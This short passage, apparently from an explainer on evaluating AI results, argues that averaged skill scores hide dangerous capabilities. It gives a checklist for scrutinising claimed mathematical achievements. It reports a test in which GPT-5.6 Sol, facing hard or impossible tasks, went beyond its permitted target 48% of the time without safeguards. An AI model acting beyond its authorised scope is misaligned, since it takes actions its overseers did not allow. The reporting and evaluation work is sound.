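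For risks like this, the score on the dangerous skill matters on its own, and averaging it with other scores hides it. Skill scores, including mathematics benchmarks and wage-weighted averages, also don't measure how a model behaves. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

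### What to ask about an announced result

- How many problems did the system try, and who chose them?
- Did somebody fix the budget and the marking rules before the test began?
- Who checked the answers, and did an expert confirm that any formal statement matches the original problem?
- How close was the solution to work that was already in print?
- What did people contribute, from choosing the question to repairing the proof?
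- How much did the whole effort cost, including the failures?
- How does the same system do on the work that the result is supposed to tell us about?
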